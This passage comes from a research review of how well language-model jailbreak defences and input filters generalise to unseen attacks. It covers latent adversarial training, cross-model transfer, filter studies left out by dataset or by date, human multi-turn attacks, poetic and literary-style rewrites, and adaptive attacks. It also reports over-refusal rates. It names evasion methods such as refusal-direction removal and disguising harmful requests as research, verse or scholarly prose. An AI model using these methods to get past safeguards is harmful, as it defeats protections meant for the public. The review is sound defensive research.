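The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by about 2.5 points. But when Yu and colleagues tested the released LAT model with their own requests and judges, PAIR worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 29.9% on the undefended model. This was a much smaller drop than in the first test.

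If the refusal score is a weighted sum w · h, LAT discourages large weights, as weight decay does, because the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖. In the two-weight model from the theory section, this could make a template shortcut worse. The harmful request with template strength 3 has harm strength 1, so a perturbation of size 1 can cancel the harm signal completely, and no rule based on harm alone can pass training. Weights of about (0.44, 0.15), which rely mostly on the template, do pass. Sheshadri and colleagues and Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training on harmful requests without templates, but a developer who added LAT to a dataset made up mostly of jailbreaks might run into it.

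A later study, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), suggests that LAT can also make the refusal signal easier to isolate. The researchers used an earlier, untargeted form of LAT on Llama 2 7B. Two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about 54% in the original chat model. After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original refused 20.4%, and a model trained with perturbed input embeddings refused 38.1%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack, but with 520 test prompts, the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could easily be chance. The advantage of the embedding method is much clearer. Only attackers with access to the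 weights can remove a direction like this, so the result matters mainly for open models.

### Flaws that models share

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that safety training alone does not explain why jailbreaks found on one model work on another. This kind of transfer is different from a defence working on unseen attack families. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. To compare how two models represent text, they checked how far the models agreed on which harmless prompts were most alike. The more similar the models' representations, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

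Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to harmless prompts, mixing in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the pair with the largest increase, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. They conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in the models' representations, not merely because safety training fails to generalise.

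*One Leak Away* (2025) offers some support. It used a starting model's activations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would also work on a fine-tuned version that had not been used to build the predictor. But the starting model, Llama 2 7B Chat, had already had safety training, so the predictor may simply have found weaknesses in that training.

Similar representations are compatible with overfitting. Two models that represent prompts in the same way and train on similar safety data should learn similar shortcuts and fail on the same attacks. The student experiment is harder to explain with shared shortcuts, since the student never saw the teacher's refusals. However, training also changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student. If only the more powerful ones still qualified, they might have worked better on any model. Testing them on an unrelated third model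 would help settle whether they do.

The revised version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than cipher jailbreaks, which relied on quirks of individual models. A shared flaw therefore explains some attack families better than others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks made directly in one language model's activations broke that model but not others, so the models' internal representations cannot be very similar.

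Fine-tuning can also repair much of the damage. Starting from the same models, ReFAT and Safe Unlearning stopped many more attacks than ordinary refusal training did. Those models must already have represented enough about the requests to make refusal possible. Angell and colleagues are probably right that some weaknesses come from the base model, and weight decay on a LoRA fine-tune would not remove them. But their evidence doesn't show that better training can't fix those weaknesses.

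### Refusing with and without reasoning

The training objective can make a large difference even with the same base model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) fine-tuned three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, with and without written reasoning before the safety decision. It tested them on StrongREJECT, here a mix of direct requests and six simple attacks, and on a more varied set of 2,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection.

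| Model and training | StrongREJECT ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no reasoning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |

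Reasoning made the models refuse fewer harmless questions and, in Llama and Gemma, resist the simple attacks much better. Reasoning made little difference on WildJailbreak. A developer who tested only the simple attacks would have greatly overestimated how well the training transferred.

A third method, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, had the lowest ASR on both tests in all three models. But it used 11,179 pairs from the safety data instead of the same mixture, so the data may explain part of its advantage.

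Reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, Llama and Gemma rely on attention heads that respond to particular words, which would leave them open to role-play and similar attacks. Such a shortcut would matter for overfitting, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on a pattern across three models, and in Gemma the ranking of the most important components varied considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. Two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint also gave different refusal results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. A simpler explanation for the different refusal direction may be that a model that reasons first has less need to decide on a refusal by the time it finishes reading the prompt.

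## Filters, newly arriving attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers often screen prompts with an input filter, a separate classifier that blocks suspicious ones before the language model answers. A filter can overfit to its training attacks just as safety fine-tuning can, but studying the problem in filters takes less compute. Simple filters train in minutes, so researchers can retrain one for each group of attacks they hold out. These filters also usually include an L2 penalty, which is closely related to weight decay, and train long enough for the penalty to have its full effect.

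### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. A little under half of the prompts were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. The filter was a linear probe on a language model's activations.

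Ordinary cross-validation trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing only on the one left out. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the filter ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

| Model that supplies the activations | Cross-validation | Whole dataset left out |
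|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. The gap varied more across individual datasets. On the six datasets with their own test prompts, the Llama filter's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when it had not trained on that dataset. On a dataset of injections hidden in the results of software tools, the Llama filter caught 98.9% of attacks and the filter for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

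Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin combined the results. Each left-out dataset has its own filter, but Fomin computed the AUC on the pooled scores from all the filters. The best cut-off score ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so the scores were not on a common scale. This can't explain the whole drop, because within one dataset, where a single filter produced all the scores, the AUC was still only 0.655.

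The filters used logistic regression with the usual penalty, which minimises

½ · ‖w‖² + C · (sum of the losses on all training prompts)

where w is the filter's weights. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. The methods section gives C = 1.0, but a footnote says that the main results used 0.1, a penalty ten times as strong. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare different values. The study therefore shows that an ordinary L2 penalty didn't prevent the gap, and leaves open whether a much stronger one would. With about 100,000 prompts, C = 0.1 corresponds to a λ of only about 0.0001 when the loss is an average over prompts. A small neural network with 10% dropout did worse than the linear filter on left-out datasets, with an AUC of 0.841.

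Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a filter can often classify a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. The two-weight model in the theory section has the same kind of shortcut, which an L2 penalty keeps because the shortcut needs only small weights.

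To find such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a very large set of features, with only a few active at a time. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight w_j in a filter trained on everything with its weight w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in a filter trained without dataset i:

r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

If r_j is below 0.5, the feature loses more than half its weight when one particular dataset is missing. This was true of 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7. Removing the 14 Llama features below 0.5 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, so other features must carry much the same information.

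Fomin then tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in result on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
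| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Remove the features with low r_j (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised detection by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on the injections in tool results, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The activations that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, so suppressing one also damages the other. There is no obvious reason why a penalty on the size of the weights would separate them either.

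When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, the AUC fell by another 2.8 points.

### Public prompts and new ones

Filters that companies release for general use have a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research, business or some other professional task.

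The raw drop in accuracy is misleading for some filters, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. A filter that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set. The two columns on the right correct for this by counting only harmful prompts. Their figures are calculated from the paper's totals, assuming each filter classified all ten harmless new prompts correctly.

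| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 43% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 51% | about 46% |

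Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears after this correction because the filter caught few harmful prompts of either kind. The drops for the three most accurate filters remain, and Qwen3Guard's drop gets slightly larger.

Young considers the smaller Granite Guardian the best at generalising because it lost only 6.5 points, but a small loss matters little if the filter is also unreliable on familiar prompts. Granite Guardian caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it misclassified about a third of the harmless ones, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. In 11.1% of cases, it responded like a chatbot instead of classifying the prompt.

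Chance cannot explain a 57-point drop, because the margin of error on the 145 new prompts is about 8 points. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern, because Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed and more than half used a research or business disguise. They may therefore be hard for any filter. In one example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's supplier database, which could be an honest question.

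Contamination is another possible explanation. Some of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, and the filters may have been trained on them. Young says the results can't prove this. A further test could use new requests written in the style of the public datasets. A filter that relied on that style would still do well on them, while one that had memorised the public prompts would do badly. The difference matters for weight decay because there is a stronger theoretical case that it reduces memorisation of individual prompts than that it reduces reliance on a style they all share.

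### Attacks in order of arrival

After a model is released, people invent attacks that it wasn't trained on. Researchers can imitate this by training on attacks known before a certain date and testing on those that appeared later.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested a filter on newly arriving attacks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as the filter on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

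The decline is fairly slow, but the test was mild. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a jailbreak-sharing site. The researchers simulated the use of these templates by drawing them at random according to how many votes they had or were gaining each day, so popular old templates kept appearing in later months. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter.

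The decline almost disappeared when they retrained the filter every week on its own classifications of the latest prompts. When set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained filter caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged filter. Retraining on human labels gave the same 99.7%. Retraining on the filter's own labels only works while the filter already recognises most of the new attacks. When the researchers started from one week of labelled data instead of a month, the filter's own labels gave clearly worse results than human labels.

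The retrained filter kept up almost perfectly with the jailbreaks of 2023, but it did very badly on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

Piet and colleagues did better on them with a method that doesn't train on jailbreaks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the method separates the suspected template from the request, inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, and checks how many kinds of harm the new answers contain. It caught 79% of successful GCG prompts and 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that defences transfer better when they target something the attacker has to keep, in this case the harmful answer. But because the method can only start once the model has given a harmful answer, it is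 better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them.

One comparison in the study resembles a test of regularisation. Training only a filter's final classification layer leaves it much less capacity to memorise templates than fine-tuning the whole model. Without retraining, the filter trained this way caught 96.4% of jailbreaks and the fully fine-tuned one caught 98.0%, when both blocked 1% of harmless prompts. The difference is within the experiment's margin of error, so there is no sign that the restriction helped with later attacks.

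### Fixing a weakness after an attack appears

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how quickly a filter could adapt. They took one successful jailbreak from each of six attack strategies and had a language model try to write 1,000 similar ones for each, aimed at other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these and on ordinary chat prompts. Average ASR fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same form and more than 15-fold on unseen variants, such as a request hidden in a paragraph instead of a table or code.

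With 1,000 attempts per strategy, training the filter on the generated examples lowered the average ASR over both kinds of test to about 1.3%, from 12% when it trained only on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks. The researchers also tried text-matching rules, which block prompts containing particular patterns of characters. These rules did well on attacks of the same form but lost much more of their advantage on the variants, as one would expect of a defence that depends on exact wording.

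Weight decay can hardly have affected these results, because even a λ of 0.1 would have shrunk each LoRA factor by only about 0.2% over roughly 350 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0001.

Both studies mostly measure how well developers can update a defence. An update turns an unseen attack into a seen one, and the defence may be just as weak against whatever comes next. Generalising in advance matters in the period before the update, when

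harmful answers ≈ attempts per day × ASR × days until the update

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a day with a new attack that works 45% of the time, and the developer needs a week to respond. The model would give about 3,150 harmful answers in that week. Halving the attack success rate on unseen attacks would prevent half of them, and so would halving the response time.

Peng and colleagues point out that rapid updates work best when each failure does little harm. If a single answer can cause a disaster, the update comes too late.

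Dated attacks would also be a good way to choose the amount of weight decay, though neither study tried this. A developer could train on the first month, choose λ by its results on the second, and test on the remaining months. This matches the decision developers face in practice, but it measures the transfer gap only if the later attacks include new families.

### People as a held-out attack

Human attackers can change their approach as a conversation develops, but most automated tests do not imitate this. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack defended models over several turns. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates for automated single-turn attacks. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models that had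 supposedly unlearned it.

This is strong evidence that the low figures did not hold for a different kind of attack. It doesn't separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations, because both changed at once. People who can see each reply and try again also have an advantage over any attack limited to one try.

More recent studies change only the wording of a single prompt. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse. Twenty handwritten poems worked 62% of the time on average across 25 models, and automatic conversions of 1,200 benchmark requests worked about 43% of the time. The automatic conversions are better evidence because they cover many more requests and don't depend on the skill of a few writers.

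In the follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models that were current in early 2026. They used a language model to rewrite requests in five scholarly or literary styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic language and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The original requests worked 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, with a range of 37% to 65% across the styles. The Indian Express reported that poetry had fooled 31 systems, but it seems to have merged the two studies, since none of the five styles is verse.

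Galisai and colleagues see these results as a sign that models may have overfitted to familiar forms of harmful request. The results fit this explanation, but they could have other causes. Each rewritten prompt gives the model a demanding task, such as analysing a story, so competing objectives may explain some of the failures. The judges were told to call an answer unsafe when in doubt, and a long literary analysis leaves more room for doubt than a plain refusal. The benchmark also has no harmless requests in the same styles, so a low ASR may partly reflect over-refusal.

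The rewritten prompts worked 9.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Models can therefore be made to resist these styles, though outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's training generalised to them or had already included something similar.

### Why a fixed test understates the risk

Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, have beaten many published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. One of the 12 was Circuit Breaker, which had held up well against unseen attacks when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama, so even very good results on unseen attacks can give a false impression of security.

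The reason is that a determined attacker can search for whatever works best. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds on a given request. If T is the set of attacks in the test and A is the set of all attacks available to the attacker, then

highest s(a) in A ≥ highest s(a) in T ≥ average s(a) in T

The left-hand side is the risk from a persistent attacker, but a typical evaluation reports something like the right-hand side. Adding attacks to T can raise the middle term, but never above the left-hand side. A fixed held-out set therefore gives a lower bound on the risk, provided the judge doesn't count failed attacks as successes. The bound also tends to loosen over time, as developers train on published attacks and attackers move on to others.

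A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing regularisers. If weight decay made no difference to the ASR on several held-out families, there would be little reason to run an adaptive test. If it did lower the ASR, the next step would be to attack the models trained with and without decay separately, with equal effort. Attacks optimised only against the model without decay might fail on the other simply because its weights are different. For models that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines the attacks separately for each defence over up to ten rounds of queries.

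Developers have also often relied on fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 reports by xAI and Meta's Llama team among works that reuse known prompts. A low attack success rate (ASR) on such prompts is hard to interpret unless the developer also says whether those prompts, or others from the same families, were in the training data.

Companies don't rely on refusals alone. In The Indian Express, an Anthropic spokesperson describes many layers of protection around Claude and says that bypassing one doesn't bypass the others. How much the layers add against a new attack depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. Suppose a filter misses 30% of the prompts in a new attack family, and the model behind it would answer 30% of the family. If the failures are independent, 9% of the prompts get through both. If the filter and the model were trained on the same jailbreaks and tend to fail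 on the same prompts, the figure could be as high as 30%.
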